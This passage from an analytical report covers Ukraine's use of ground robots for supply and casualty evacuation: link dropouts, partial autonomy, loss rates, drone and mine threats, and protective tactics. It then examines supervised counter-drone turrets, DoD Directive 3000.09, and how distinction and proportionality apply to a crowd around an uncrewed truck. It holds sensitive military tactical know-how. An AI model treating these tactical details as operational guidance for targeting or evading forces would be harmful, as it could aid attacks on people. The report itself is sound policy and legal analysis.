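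A robot that loses its link can do little except stop and wait unless it has software to drive it. Eugene, a company commander in the 92nd, once navigated for another unit that relied solely on Starlink and was bringing back a casualty. The connection dropped every five metres, and the 1.7-kilometre trip took two and a half hours instead of the 13 minutes it would have taken at eight kilometres an hour. Each stop left the wounded soldier on an open road. Eugene thought 95 out of 100 such missions would fail.

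If the link does not return, the crew can bring a relay closer, send a recovery robot or abandon the machine. The link is the biggest constraint on robot operations, and depending on a single satellite provider is risky, according to Maksym Chebotarov's interview with Vladyslav Urubkov of Come Back Alive, a foundation that supports the Ukrainian military (Transatlantic Dialogue Center, *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series*, 2026).

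### How much of the driving is automated?

Software that keeps a robot driving when the connection drops would solve part of this problem. In October 2026, Khartiia's 21st "Lava" Regiment reported the first autonomous supply mission of its kind in combat. According to *93% of route without operator*, by the news site Censor.NET, the robot drove 93 percent of a 20-kilometre route by itself and an operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres. UNIAN's statement that it travelled nearly 20 kilometres without human intervention is therefore wrong.

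Another robot had first driven the route and built a three-dimensional model of it with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The supply robot navigated with this model and used cameras to recognise the road, its edges and obstacles. An operator could change the route or set the speed for each section.

This is close to leader-follower driving with a long delay, except that a robot replaces the crewed lead truck. Somebody still has to get the lead robot along the route first, and if the road has changed since then, the supply robot depends on its cameras.

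The battalion's commander, Andrii Kopach, said the operator was becoming a dispatcher who intervenes only where necessary, and that the goal was one dispatcher for several robots. At eight kilometres an hour, the trip would take two and a half hours, and the operator would drive for only about ten minutes of it, to cover 1.4 kilometres. That would leave time for other robots if they needed help at different times. But this was one successful mission on a route the regiment had prepared, when Ukrainian robots were completing about a thousand missions a day. Remote driving is still the normal method in late 2026.

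### Training operators and forming units

The 33rd's operator, a 54-year-old with the call sign Sid, had been in the army for six months and had hardly seen a ground robot before. He learned of the assignment a day before deployment and trained for several days near the front with operators from neighbouring units. Full training usually takes several months, but Sid's commander thinks the short course is adequate because the robots are fairly simple to operate and the soldiers have combat experience.

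A new operator may learn the controls in days but still choose a bad route. Andrei Kushniarou, the battalion commander quoted by Euromaidan Press, has seen crews use the same road for half a year, which gives Russian drone pilots time to learn it. The army has no settled doctrine for ground robots, and operators lack the simulators that FPV pilots train on. Good instructors are scarce because front-line units need them too, and what they teach is out of date in about six months.

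The 3rd Assault Brigade began building its own school in January 2025. The school trained about 1,200 people in its first year, but many were civilians on the basic course, and only 257 soldiers completed the advanced one. That is about one advanced-course graduate for each of the 230 units that had robots by June 2026. Other schools also produce graduates, and the first of them received certification in 2025, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026).

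Pavlov is more concerned about engineers. Every unit needs a workshop with mechanics, welders, radio technicians and network specialists, but he says nobody in Ukraine systematically trains engineers for the military. The school plans a course for them.

The new units are organised around this mix of skills. Khartiia formed a robot company within an uncrewed-systems battalion, and the same team prepares the machines, plans the missions and carries them out. The 3rd Assault Brigade has a battalion for ground robots, with a development team that writes its own software. Operators and engineers who work together can fix a recurring fault quickly, but each brigade may develop software that no other brigade can use.

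### Do robots save manpower?

The commander of the Third Army Corps wants to replace a third of its front-line infantry with robots by the end of 2026. An instructor in the same corps says the aim is to replace a third of the tasks infantry do. That is easier than replacing a third of the soldiers, who may still be needed to run the robots.

The 92nd's supply run involved five people for one robot: a company commander, a van driver, an operator, a navigator and a camera-drone pilot. That count excludes mechanics, loaders and the soldiers at the destination. The Lowy Institute's *Drone wall, robot shield* also describes robot missions as labour-intensive.

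Whether this saves labour depends on what the robot replaces. Suppose a brigade has to deliver ten tonnes a day, roughly what the 3rd Assault Brigade reports, and a person carries about 20 kilograms, as Pavlov's brigade estimates. Suppose also that a carrier makes one trip a day, that robot teams of five and pickup crews of two each make two trips a day, and that a pickup carries 500 kilograms.

| Method | Load per trip | Trips per day | People needed |
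|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 20 kg | 500 | 500 |
| Ground robot | 250 kg | 40 | 100 |
| Pickup | 500 kg | 20 | 20 |

Robots need far less labour than carrying everything by hand, but about five times as many people as pickups. Including a workshop of twelve people, or even several such workshops, would not change that ranking. Pavlov says that robots have replaced pickups and armoured vehicles in some units. Those units have probably become safer while using more labour per tonne, though pickups keep their labour advantage only as long as their crews survive.

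Urubkov's interview concludes that robots change the structure of manpower but do not reduce the need for it, since the work shifts to operators, repair crews, communications specialists and planners. That is right for the supply units, but an army that loses fewer soldiers also has to replace fewer, and this may be the larger saving.

How much the robots reduce casualties is uncertain. The General Staff credits them with a cut of up to 30 percent, but Defense News does not explain how the figure was calculated. A Khartiia operator with the call sign Hornet said that his team's work saved about thirteen soldiers' lives a week. At that rate, one team would prevent nearly 700 deaths a year, so the number more likely counts soldiers who did not have to make the trip.

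Automated driving would remove only some of the labour. If one dispatcher could oversee several robots, each team might not need its own operator and navigator, two of the five people in the example. It would still need someone to drive the van to the launch site, under the same threat from drones.

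## How supply robots are attacked and protected in Ukraine

Russian drones destroy most of the ground robots that Ukraine loses, according to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, and mines, jamming and rough ground stop many others. Ukrainian crews try to hide their robots and get warning of attacks, but they still expect to lose many robots.

### From detection to destruction

The kill zone is the strip along the front where drones watch constantly and strike whatever moves. By August 2026 it was 15 to 20 kilometres deep in the busiest sectors, according to Euromaidan Press' *Armor can barely reach Ukraine’s front now*. At eight kilometres an hour, a robot needs about two to two and a half hours to cross it each way. Bidochko describes a much slower trip, a rescue near Pokrovsk in March 2026 in which a robot took 12 hours to drive about 12 kilometres each way.

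Usually a surveillance drone spots the robot, and a pilot then flies an FPV drone out to hit it. ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* also describes "sleeper" drones, which lie on the ground beside a supply road until a target approaches. A fibre-optic cable links each one to its pilot, so jamming cannot break the connection.

Drones also lay mines, so a road that was safe one day may be mined the next. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* explains how Ukrainian units cut off a Russian position. Bomber drones scatter mines and tyre-piercing spikes on the routes to it, delayed-action munitions crater the roads, and FPV drones attack whatever still gets through. The attackers can let some trips through as long as the enemy loses at least as much on each trip as it delivers. Russian forces use many of the same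 methods on Ukrainian supply roads.

Artillery seems less dangerous to a moving robot. ArmyInform's *They set it on fire, but it kept going* (2025) reports that the crew of MAUL, a fast robot for evacuating the wounded, say it survived about 30 nearby shell bursts. ArmyInform is the Ukrainian military's news agency and clearly admires the machine. Shells are presumably more effective against a robot that has stopped, or against the people loading it.

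A robot that loses its control link to jamming usually stops, which makes it an easy target. Bidochko reports that since mid-2026 Russia has used equipment that floods the satellite frequencies Starlink terminals depend on.

### How long does a robot last?

Supply robots near Pokrovsk survived an average of two sorties, according to The Insider's *Robots in arms*. But a soldier quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* said his unit had used one Termit robot for 18 sorties in a month. The BBC's *In Ukraine's 'kill-zone', robots are a lifeline to troops* and Euromaidan Press give further figures.

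| Where | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Pokrovsk, November 2025 | One robot in three reaches the city | BBC, from an officer of the 7th Corps |
| Pokrovsk sector | Two sorties per robot | The Insider |
| "Some conditions" | Four robots in five fail to arrive | Lowy Institute, from an officer |
| Azov Brigade, late 2025 | More than 10 robots lost a month | Euromaidan Press, from operators |
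| One unnamed brigade, late 2025 | Two to five robots lost a day | Bidochko, from a manufacturer |
| One unnamed unit | 18 sorties by one robot in a month | Lowy Institute, from a soldier |

The difference between two sorties and 18 is too large to be luck. A robot with a 50% chance of being lost on each sortie would last two on average, and only about one in 260,000 would survive 18. The Termit must have worked on a much safer route.

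The Azov Brigade's robots delivered 20 to 25 tonnes a month. At 250 kilograms a trip, that is 80 to 100 trips, and the brigade lost at least one robot for every eight to ten. This loss rate is probably closer to the national average than the Pokrovsk figure. If robots everywhere lasted only two sorties, the 31,398 missions of October 2026 would have used up more than 15,000 of them, as many as Ukrainian industry delivered in all of 2025. At one loss per ten missions, Ukraine would have lost about 3,100 that month.

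The figure of two to five a day is harder to believe as a long-term average. It would mean 60 to 150 robots a month for one brigade, when the average Ukrainian unit with robots completed about 43 missions in November 2025. Either the brigade was exceptional or the manufacturer was describing the brigade's bad days. The arrival rates also don't translate directly into loss rates, because a robot that fails to arrive may have turned back or been recovered later.

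Counts based on published photographs and videos are far too low. The Insider cites two websites that had confirmed the loss of 207 Ukrainian robots by 1 April 2026. One brigade losing two to five robots a day would reach that number within about three and a half months. Units have better data because they record how often each robot returns, according to the Transatlantic Dialogue Center's interview with Urubkov.

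### Staying out of sight

RUSI reports that crews plan supply runs by day and carry them out at night. Darkness hides the robots from ordinary cameras but not from thermal ones. In CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline*, Eugene of the 92nd Assault Brigade says electric robots are harder to detect because they give off little heat, but The Insider writes that a robot shows up bright red on surveillance screens in cold weather. Both can be right, because an electric motor is cooler than a truck's engine but may still be the warmest thing in view on frozen ground.

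Bad weather gives better protection because FPV drones cannot operate in it and strong wind shortens the flights of surveillance drones. But it also grounds the small drones that guide the robots, and mud drains the robots' batteries. A commander in the 3rd Assault Brigade said that the robots' share of its logistics fell from as much as 80 percent in summer to about 50 percent, partly because of worsening weather.

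Changing the route makes an ambush harder to prepare, but planners have few alternatives where only two roads are usable. They can still vary where the trip ends. RUSI describes drop-off points set some distance from the infantry's positions, so that the enemy does not find those positions by following the robot with a drone. The soldiers then have to walk further in the open to collect their supplies.

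Their small size also helps protect the robots. The Termit would fit in a bicycle lane, and Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, considers ground robots far harder to spot than trucks or cars. Workshops add camouflage, but one operator told the BBC that the Russians can still find and destroy a robot no matter how well its crew hides it or how fast it moves.

Speed shortens the time a robot is exposed and makes it harder to hit. MAUL is built on a petrol quad bike's chassis, and accounts put its top speed at 60 or 70 kilometres an hour. At 60 kilometres an hour, it could cross a 15-kilometre kill zone in 15 minutes. Broken roads and weak communication links prevent this, and on its best-known mission it averaged less than 11 kilometres an hour.

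### Surviving a hit or stopping the drone

MAUL carries its passenger in an armoured capsule that has withstood shrapnel, and its crew say the robot once kept going after hits from FPV drones set it on fire. Most supply robots have much less protection. Armour adds weight, heat and cost, and Bidochko writes that Ukraine has largely accepted higher losses in return for robots that are mobile and quick to replace.

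Soldiers hang netting over the main supply routes to catch incoming drones, which lets vehicles move quickly underneath. Putting it up takes people and time, so it suits a busy road in the rear better than a forest track that a robot may use only twice. A cage around the robot works similarly, by setting off the drone's charge early. But each kilogram of steel reduces the cargo the robot can carry by a kilogram, and the cage makes a low vehicle taller.

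Many robots are big enough to carry a jammer, which can break a radio-controlled drone's link to its pilot but does not work against fibre-optic drones. The jammer may also cut the robot's own link or the video feed from a friendly drone overhead. RUSI warns that units have to coordinate their jamming even within a single platoon.

That friendly drone is the closest thing most robots have to an escort. It helps with navigation and can also alert the operator to threats, so that the operator can stop the robot or drive it into cover. Small camera drones fly for less than an hour, so a long trip needs several of them. On one winter evacuation, three wounded soldiers riding on a Lava regiment robot watched the sky for drones themselves and wiped mud and ice off the robot's camera.

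They could do this because they were lying in the open. A soldier in a closed capsule like MAUL's is better protected from shrapnel but cannot see out, and would struggle to get out if the robot stopped. A Ukrainian platoon commander told LB.ua that the Termit's open stretcher has only a ballistic blanket for protection but is easier to leave.

Interceptor drones help mainly by bringing down surveillance drones before they can direct an attack. They are less useful against an FPV drone on its final approach, for which RUSI lists jamming and gun turrets. The 92nd would like robots with such turrets to drive ahead and clear the way. Ukraine is testing automated turrets in combat, but supply runs do not yet normally include them.

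Existing armed robots mostly deal with other threats. The machine-gun robot that held a position for about six weeks guarded a village crossroads against infantry. Kirichenko reports that it needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours, while The Insider reports that its operators brought it back every evening. According to the Lowy Institute, another robot carries Igla missiles, designed to shoot down low-flying aircraft.

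A convincing decoy would have to move and give off heat, so it would cost nearly as much as a simple robot. It could still be worth using to draw a waiting drone away from a robot carrying a wounded soldier. For ordinary cargo, a crew would usually do better to send a second loaded robot instead of a decoy.

The soldiers who bring robots forward rely on hiding, speed and shotguns. A shotgun works against fibre-optic drones, but only at short range, where the drone's explosion may still hurt someone. Someone also has to watch the sky. In the infantry sections that RUSI studied, one soldier in each team of three does this while the team moves. The BBC saw two soldiers unload a robot at night. If one of them had stood guard, the other would have had to unload it alone.

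### Why robots seldom travel in convoys

The gun trucks that escorted convoys in Iraq could fire back at attackers beside the road. In Ukraine, the pilot of a drone attacking a supply robot may be in a cellar many kilometres away, beyond the range of any gun that could travel with the robot. An escort can at most shoot down the drone, and the pilot can send another.

A column is also easier to notice than a single machine, and a wreck can block a narrow track for everything behind it. Driving together saves no labour while each robot needs its own operator. Robots therefore mostly travel alone or in small groups, and units spread their supplies over several trips and routes.

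Suppose four robots each have a one-in-three chance of arriving, as at Pokrovsk. If they travel separately and losing one doesn't change the others' chances, the chance that at least one arrives is about 80 percent. If they travel together and either all arrive or all are lost to one ambush, that chance falls to 33 percent. The average amount delivered is the same, but for soldiers who have run out of water, it matters more that at least one robot arrives.

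The opposite can be true if the attackers have plenty of targets but few drones. Ukrainian drone teams see far more targets than they can hit, according to RUSI. If Russian teams have the same problem, a group of four might lose one robot to the waiting drone while the other three drive past.

Rivero, writing for the Modern War Institute, proposes escorting cargo robots with other robots that carry jammers, interceptor drones or turrets. For ordinary supplies, this looks uneconomical. At about $10,000 per robot and one loss in every ten trips, an escort that prevented every loss would save an average of $1,000 a trip while putting at least one more robot at risk. The case for escorts is much stronger near Pokrovsk or when the cargo is a wounded soldier.

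### Seven attempts to rescue one soldier

In November 2025, the 1st Separate Medical Battalion used MAUL to bring back a badly wounded soldier who had been trapped in a Russian-occupied settlement for 33 days. According to The Insider and Bidochko, the Ukrainians lost six robots in earlier attempts. Censor.NET's *64 km route, mission duration* says that six attempts had failed, but not whether a robot was lost in each.

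The seventh attempt took 5 hours and 58 minutes. MAUL struck a mine and drove the remaining 37 kilometres on a damaged wheel. A drone dropped a munition on it, but the capsule protected the soldier. The drive was 64 kilometres long, though Rivero gives that figure as the settlement's distance inside Russian-held territory.

Six robots cost $60,000 at $10,000 each, or about $140,000 if they are models priced at over a million hryvnias. Ukraine pays 15 million hryvnias, or about $340,000, to the family of each soldier killed. That payment is a crude measure of what a death costs, but even by that measure, losing six robots was cheaper than losing one rescuer.

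MAUL replaces an evacuation vehicle that needs a crew of four. Six failed attempts with such a vehicle would have put a crew member in danger 24 times. CEPA reports a case in which a drone hit an armoured vehicle sent to collect one casualty, killing the driver, and six more soldiers were injured on later missions to rescue the same person.

But few commanders would send seven crews down the same road. After one or two failures, they would probably leave the soldier where he was and hope that conditions improved. The robots mainly helped by making further attempts acceptable. Other rescues also took several tries. A robot of the 57th Brigade reached a wounded soldier in Vovchansk only on the fourth attempt, which alone took two days (ArmyInform, *Eight months on position*, 2026). In 2025, another crew lost a robot to two anti-tank mines before a second one brought out three wounded men (Euromaidan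 Press, *Ukrainian ground drone rescues three wounded soldiers stranded for month*, 2025).

When a robot is sent to evacuate a casualty, the Russians can destroy only the machine on its way out, but on the way back they can also kill the casualty. Ihor Lutsenko, a Ukrainian serviceman, told LB.ua that this has happened repeatedly. An Azov operator said his unit uses robots to bring back the dead but avoids using them for the wounded. If soldiers can keep a casualty alive with medicine delivered by drone, waiting for fog or a quieter night may be safer than leaving at once.

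A supply robot that makes two deliveries of 250 kilograms before it is destroyed replaces 10 to 25 trips on foot. In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*, a director at the manufacturer RoverTech says that carrying 500 kilograms to a position can take up to ten soldiers. The 3rd Assault Brigade assumes 20 kilograms per person, in which case the same load would take 25 soldiers.

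The Insider calculates that one death payment would buy and deploy about 35 robots. Even at Pokrovsk's loss rate, those robots would replace 350 to 875 trips on foot. By this narrow measure, robots are cheaper if carrying supplies by hand kills more than one soldier in every 350 to 875 trips, which is very likely on a road that drones watch day and night. The calculation leaves out the danger to the robot's own crew.

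### How many robots has Russia lost?

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that its drones destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between January and late November 2026. LB.ua's *Сили оборони уразили понад 4000 ворожих НРК від початку року* (2026), which reports the total, adds that every hit was recorded on video and that Brave1 specialists checked the footage. The monthly count peaked at more than 500 in August, then fell to 498 in September and 466 in October.

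The General Staff has a lower count for a longer period, 3,213 Russian ground robots from 2022 to 23 November 2026 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). It first published this category on 3 May, starting at 1,306, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just added a new line to its Russian-losses ledger*. It has since added about nine robots a day, compared with about 16 a day in the ministry's figures for August to October.

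Part of the gap may come from what each body counts. The ministry includes disabled robots, which the Russians can repair and lose again, whereas the General Staff's category is for destroyed robots. Similarly, Ukrainian analysts told RUSI that drones destroy only about half as many Russian guns as Ukraine publicly claims, because crews recover and repair many damaged ones. Photographs and videos confirmed only 71 Russian robot losses by 1 April 2026, but such counts miss most Ukrainian losses too.

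The ministry also says that these losses force Russia to use scarce armoured vehicles or soldiers for supply runs, which raises its casualties. This is plausible, but the number of robots hit does not prove it. The Insider gives other reasons why Russian units may send people. In February 2026 they lost access to unregistered Starlink terminals, and robots controlled by ordinary radio lose their signal in any dip in the ground. Alexei Chadayev, who heads a Russian drone developer, admitted that robot use had declined. He partly blamed commanders' fear of losing expensive equipment, which makes it easier for some of them to risk a soldier than a robot.

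### Attacks on operators and their shelters

A robot's operator survives when the robot is destroyed, as RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes, so the Russians have good reason to look for the operator. RUSI reports that they systematically attack Ukrainian drone pilots, command posts and jamming stations with artillery, rockets, glide bombs and fibre-optic drones. They aim to push the pilots back so that their drones cannot reach as far.

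Robot operators can move back from the front more easily than FPV pilots can. An FPV drone will probably crash if its video arrives two seconds late, but a robot driving at 12 to 15 kilometres an hour covers only seven or eight metres in that time. Some brigades therefore drive their robots from well behind the front.

RUSI reports that units keep evacuation robots two to five kilometres from the forward positions, where a team digs a shelter and maintains them. Robots that come and go from the same shelter could reveal its location. The German broadcaster DW quotes a Ukrainian soldier as saying that both sides send attack drones as soon as they find a hideout.

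Some operators still go forward themselves. In autumn 2025, a robot operator with the call sign Auditor went into Pokrovsk with a military doctor to evacuate wounded soldiers. Russian drones soon spotted them, and they ran into a nearby house. Russian forces attacked it with drones, artillery and mortars for 59 minutes before the two men escaped into the building next door.

Russian operators may face this danger more often. Without Starlink, some have to stay close to their robots to keep the radio link, so a Ukrainian drone that follows a robot may also find its operator.

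## Who decides to fire when an uncrewed convoy is attacked

An army can defend uncrewed supply trucks with soldiers in escort vehicles, remotely fired guns, or turrets that find and shoot targets by themselves while a person supervises. There are only a few seconds to decide whether to fire at a diving drone. There is more time when a crowd of civilians surrounds a stopped truck, but the decision is much harder.

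### A few seconds for each drone

In May 2026, US soldiers at Fort Bragg in North Carolina tested ammunition against FPV drones flying faster than 40 mph, as Strout reports in *Learning Lessons from Ukraine* (2026). At 40 mph a drone covers about 18 metres a second. According to 9 Mothers' *Edda / AI POINT DEFENSE*, the company's Edda turret, which fires a shotgun, works at 10 to 100 metres. The time available to shoot a drone that flies straight at it is:

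time in range = (longest range − shortest range) ÷ drone speed

This gives about five seconds at 40 mph and two and a half at 80 mph.

| Defence | Who identifies the drone | Who authorises the shot | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed escort | A gunner, by eye and ear | The gunner, under the convoy's rules | The gunner's reaction time |
| Remotely fired weapon | An operator, on video | The operator, for each target | The operator's reaction time plus the delay on the link |
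| Supervised turret | Software | Whoever switches the turret on; a supervisor can stop it | Under three seconds, by one manufacturers' claim |

An escort gunner does not depend on a communications link, but may be too far from the truck under attack. With 100-metre gaps between trucks, a shotgun can protect little more than the gunner's own vehicle. A turret with a 100-metre range has the same limitation, so almost every truck would need one.

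The link to a remotely fired weapon adds little delay if it works as well as the one in Luxembourg, where video delay and command together took about a quarter of a second. If the operator then needs two seconds to recognise each drone and approve the shot, they could deal with two drones arriving together at 40 mph, but a third would get through. At 80 mph, the second would get through. Sensors that detect drones further out would help, because the operator could approve the target before it came within range. If the enemy jams the link, the gun cannot fire.

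A supervised turret avoids this queue. According to 9 Mothers' published figures, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Self-driving Ford F-250 truck with shotgun-equipped drone-killing turret*, the Edda turret turns five degrees in under 15 milliseconds. At that rate it could face the opposite way in about half a second. Defence Industry Europe's *Echodyne and Moog demonstrate reconfigurable weapon platform for counter-drone missions* reports the companies' claim that a different, radar-guided weapon detected, locked on to and engaged drones in less than three seconds.

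At these speeds a supervisor has little chance of stopping a wrong shot. The most important decision is when to switch the turret on, and the supervisor may make it long before any drone appears.

### The shotgun turret at Fort Bragg

The US Army tried the Edda turret on an uncrewed, self-driving Ford F-250 pickup during the Project Sandhills exercise in August 2026. The pickup clears a lane through a minefield by firing a rocket that pulls a line of explosives across it. Forterra, which supplied the driving software, calls the vehicle MAUL, the same name as the Ukrainian evacuation robot. Roaten reports in *US Army to experiment with C-UAS for autonomous breaching vehicles* that the Army added the turret because FPV drones could stop such a vehicle before it finished clearing the lane.

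Military Times reports that drones attacked the truck during a search for mines, and that its automated turret destroyed them while the truck drove itself. The turret detects a drone by sound, then locks on with a camera and fires. Unlike radar, a microphone emits nothing that an enemy could detect. Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026) describes the turret destroying two targets as they flew overhead.

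These accounts do not give the number of drones that attacked, their speed or how many the turret missed. Tom's Hardware asked for the share of drones destroyed by one shot and the number that Edda can handle per minute. A target passing overhead may also behave differently from a drone diving at the truck. The exercise shows that a light turret can hit drones from an uncrewed vehicle, but not that it could protect a convoy from several at once. At about 23 kilograms, Edda should not be too heavy for a PLS, which carries more than 16 tons.

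Accounts also differ on how autonomous the turret was. Defense Daily's *Army Begins Assessing Counter-Drone Technology To Aid Countermine Efforts* calls it semi-autonomous. A caption in the U.S. Army's *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield* (2026) describes its weapon as "human-authorized". That could mean that a soldier approved each shot, or that a soldier switched the turret on and let it fire at any drones that came, and US policy treats these two arrangements differently.

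### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to a self-driving truck only if the truck carries a weapon with some autonomy.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous system engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A general class of target does not count as a specific group, so a turret that a soldier has told to shoot any FPV drone is autonomous. The same turret is semi-autonomous if the soldier approves each drone.

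Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve every shot. Horowitz points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that officials often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that US policy does not contain. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for leaving the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" unclear.

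The directive does require the military to test the weapon realistically against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intends, and if it cannot, it must stop or request the operator's input. Its controls must show clearly what the operator has to do, what the machine will do, and how to switch functions on and off. A convoy commander might, for example, allow a turret to fire on an open road but require the supervisor to switch it off before the convoy reaches a village.

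Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. Supervised weapons that defend vehicles are exempt from this review under certain conditions.

| Condition | Defending a vehicle with people aboard | Defending a remotely piloted or autonomous vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Materiel (equipment) only | Materiel only |
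| Supervision | An operator can intervene and end the engagement | The same |
| Attack | "Time-critical or saturation attacks" | Not specified |
| Scope | Local defence, from the vehicle itself or through a network | The vehicle must be "operationally deployed" |

On paper, the exemption for uncrewed vehicles is looser than the one for crewed vehicles, because the attack need not be urgent or overwhelming. It is also newer, since the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) exempted only the defence of crewed platforms and installations. In a mixed convoy, identical turrets on the crewed lead truck and the uncrewed follower would come under different exemptions.

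Under either exemption, the military must still test the weapon, review its legality and preserve human judgment. Neither exemption covers a turret that selects human targets by itself. The directive does not ban such a turret, but the turret would need both rounds of senior approval unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waived them for urgent military need. Commanders may not let a turret that is exempt as an anti-drone weapon choose human targets.

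On a strict reading, a turret with an automatic mode for drones and a manual mode for people needs senior review, even if an operator would aim every shot fired at a person. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons applies only if they have no autonomous mode, and the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles covers only materiel targets.

The exemption requires an operator who can intervene, but an enemy may jam the operator's link to the turret just before sending in fibre-optic drones, which jamming cannot stop. The turret would then either keep firing without effective supervision or shut down and leave the truck defenceless. Putting the supervisor in the lead truck or an escort would shorten the link and make it harder to jam. The directive poses fewer problems for an automatic jammer, because it exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons used against materiel even when they are unsupervised.

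### US rules under revision

These conditions may change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

Congress is also considering how to define human judgment. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft that would require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how the weapon selected targets. For a convoy, those records could help investigators learn why a turret fired after its link failed. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon.

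Other changes point towards less human control. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, under which AI would start actions while people monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The department's stated practice is stricter than the 2023 directive requires.

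A memo of 28 September 2026 also calls for quicker approval of counter-drone weapons, with legal reviews taking no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo does not change the rules on using these weapons.

### A crowd around an empty truck

Suppose forty people block an uncrewed truck on a village road. The truck stops, and a man climbs up and starts handing down boxes. An operator can fire the truck's gun remotely, and the nearest escort is ten minutes away.

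The operator must first apply **distinction**, the rule that an attack may target fighters and military objects but not civilians. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts the basic rule of distinction.

Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set three tests for this in its 2009 guidance: the act must be likely to cause military harm or to kill, injure or destroy; it must cause that harm directly; and its purpose must be to support one side against the other. A villager who takes water for the family may look the same on video as someone who takes mortar bombs for an insurgent group, but the villager fails the last test and the other person probably meets all three.

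If the operator somehow knows that the man is an insurgent, he is a lawful target, but the people around him are not. **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Saving a few boxes of rations could hardly justify firing into a crowd. Stopping the theft of anti-aircraft missiles would bring a much greater advantage, but the danger to bystanders would be the same. The operator must also take feasible precautions, such as giving a loudspeaker warning or waiting until the man has left the crowd.

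Whether soldiers may use force only to protect property depends mainly on who is attacking or stealing it. They may shoot an enemy fighter who attacks an uncrewed truck, because fighters are lawful targets even when nobody is in danger. Policing standards are the better guide for civilians who are only stealing. The United Nations' 1990 principles for law enforcement allow intentional lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life, which rules out intentionally killing someone for stealing food or water.

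US rules for security duty make an exception for "inherently dangerous property" such as weapons and ammunition. They can allow deadly force to prevent its theft because stolen ammunition may later kill people. On operations abroad, the mission's rules of engagement determine which property soldiers may defend and how. A commander who sends out uncrewed trucks should therefore settle before departure whether and how each type of cargo may be defended.

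With a driver aboard, self-defence could also justify force. If someone smashed the cab window with an iron bar and reached for the driver, US rules would allow necessary and proportionate force against that person. Taking boxes off the back would not justify force in self-defence, though a frightened driver surrounded by a crowd might find it hard to tell theft from the start of an attack. A remote operator is not in danger, so they can watch for several minutes, consult the commander or let the cargo go. The operator may still have to defend other people, for example if the crowd attacks an escort crew that has just arrived.

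A loaded truck that drives away through a crowd can kill people, just as shooting can, and the operator who orders it to move is responsible for that decision too. An anti-drone turret can also endanger the crowd. If a drone dives at the truck, a low shot may hit someone, but letting the drone through may kill more people. Edda reportedly tracks drones by sound and sight, but tracking alone does not determine which risk is greater. The supervisor would have to judge that, probably by deciding whether to leave the turret on as the crowd gathered.

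### The Red Cross and states on new limits

The ICRC has called since 2021 for binding international rules on autonomous weapons. It wants to ban those that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. It would allow others only against objects that are military by nature, with limits on time and area, effective human supervision, and no civilians present. A turret that shoots only drones could meet these conditions on an empty desert road but not in the village. The 2023 US directive has no general ban on using such a turret near civilians. The ICRC would also ban a turret that selects human targets by itself, while US officials could approve one.

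Many states, including Austria, Brazil and Pakistan, want a treaty on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution to hold further talks, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, mentions a joint statement that 42 states made to the UN expert group on these weapons in September 2025. The states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft text.

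Russia and the United States oppose a new treaty and argue that existing law is enough. The United States voted for the 2024 resolution but against its successor in 2025. When talks resumed in Geneva in March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) urged other governments to oppose the Pentagon's position.

Some governments rely on general standards of human control instead. The British Ministry of Defence uses "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care and clear human responsibility. These leave roughly as much room for interpretation as the American phrase. Even the term "autonomous weapons" is disputed, as Tan argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). A treaty covering convoy turrets would have to specify whether switching one on for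 an hour counts as a human decision to fire at every drone that arrives in that time.

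## The arguments for and against keeping people in the convoy

When people say that a convoy still needs humans, they may mean any of three things:

- Someone must be **aboard** each truck, like the monitors in RAND's minimally manned convoy.
- Someone must be **nearby**, for example in an escort vehicle or a recovery team.
- Someone must be **able to intervene from somewhere**, perhaps from a control station far behind the front.

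Acting on these claims would put very different numbers of people in danger. Placing one soldier in each of ten trucks puts ten people in the cabs, whereas a single recovery team can serve all ten trucks, and a remote operator may be out of the enemy's reach.

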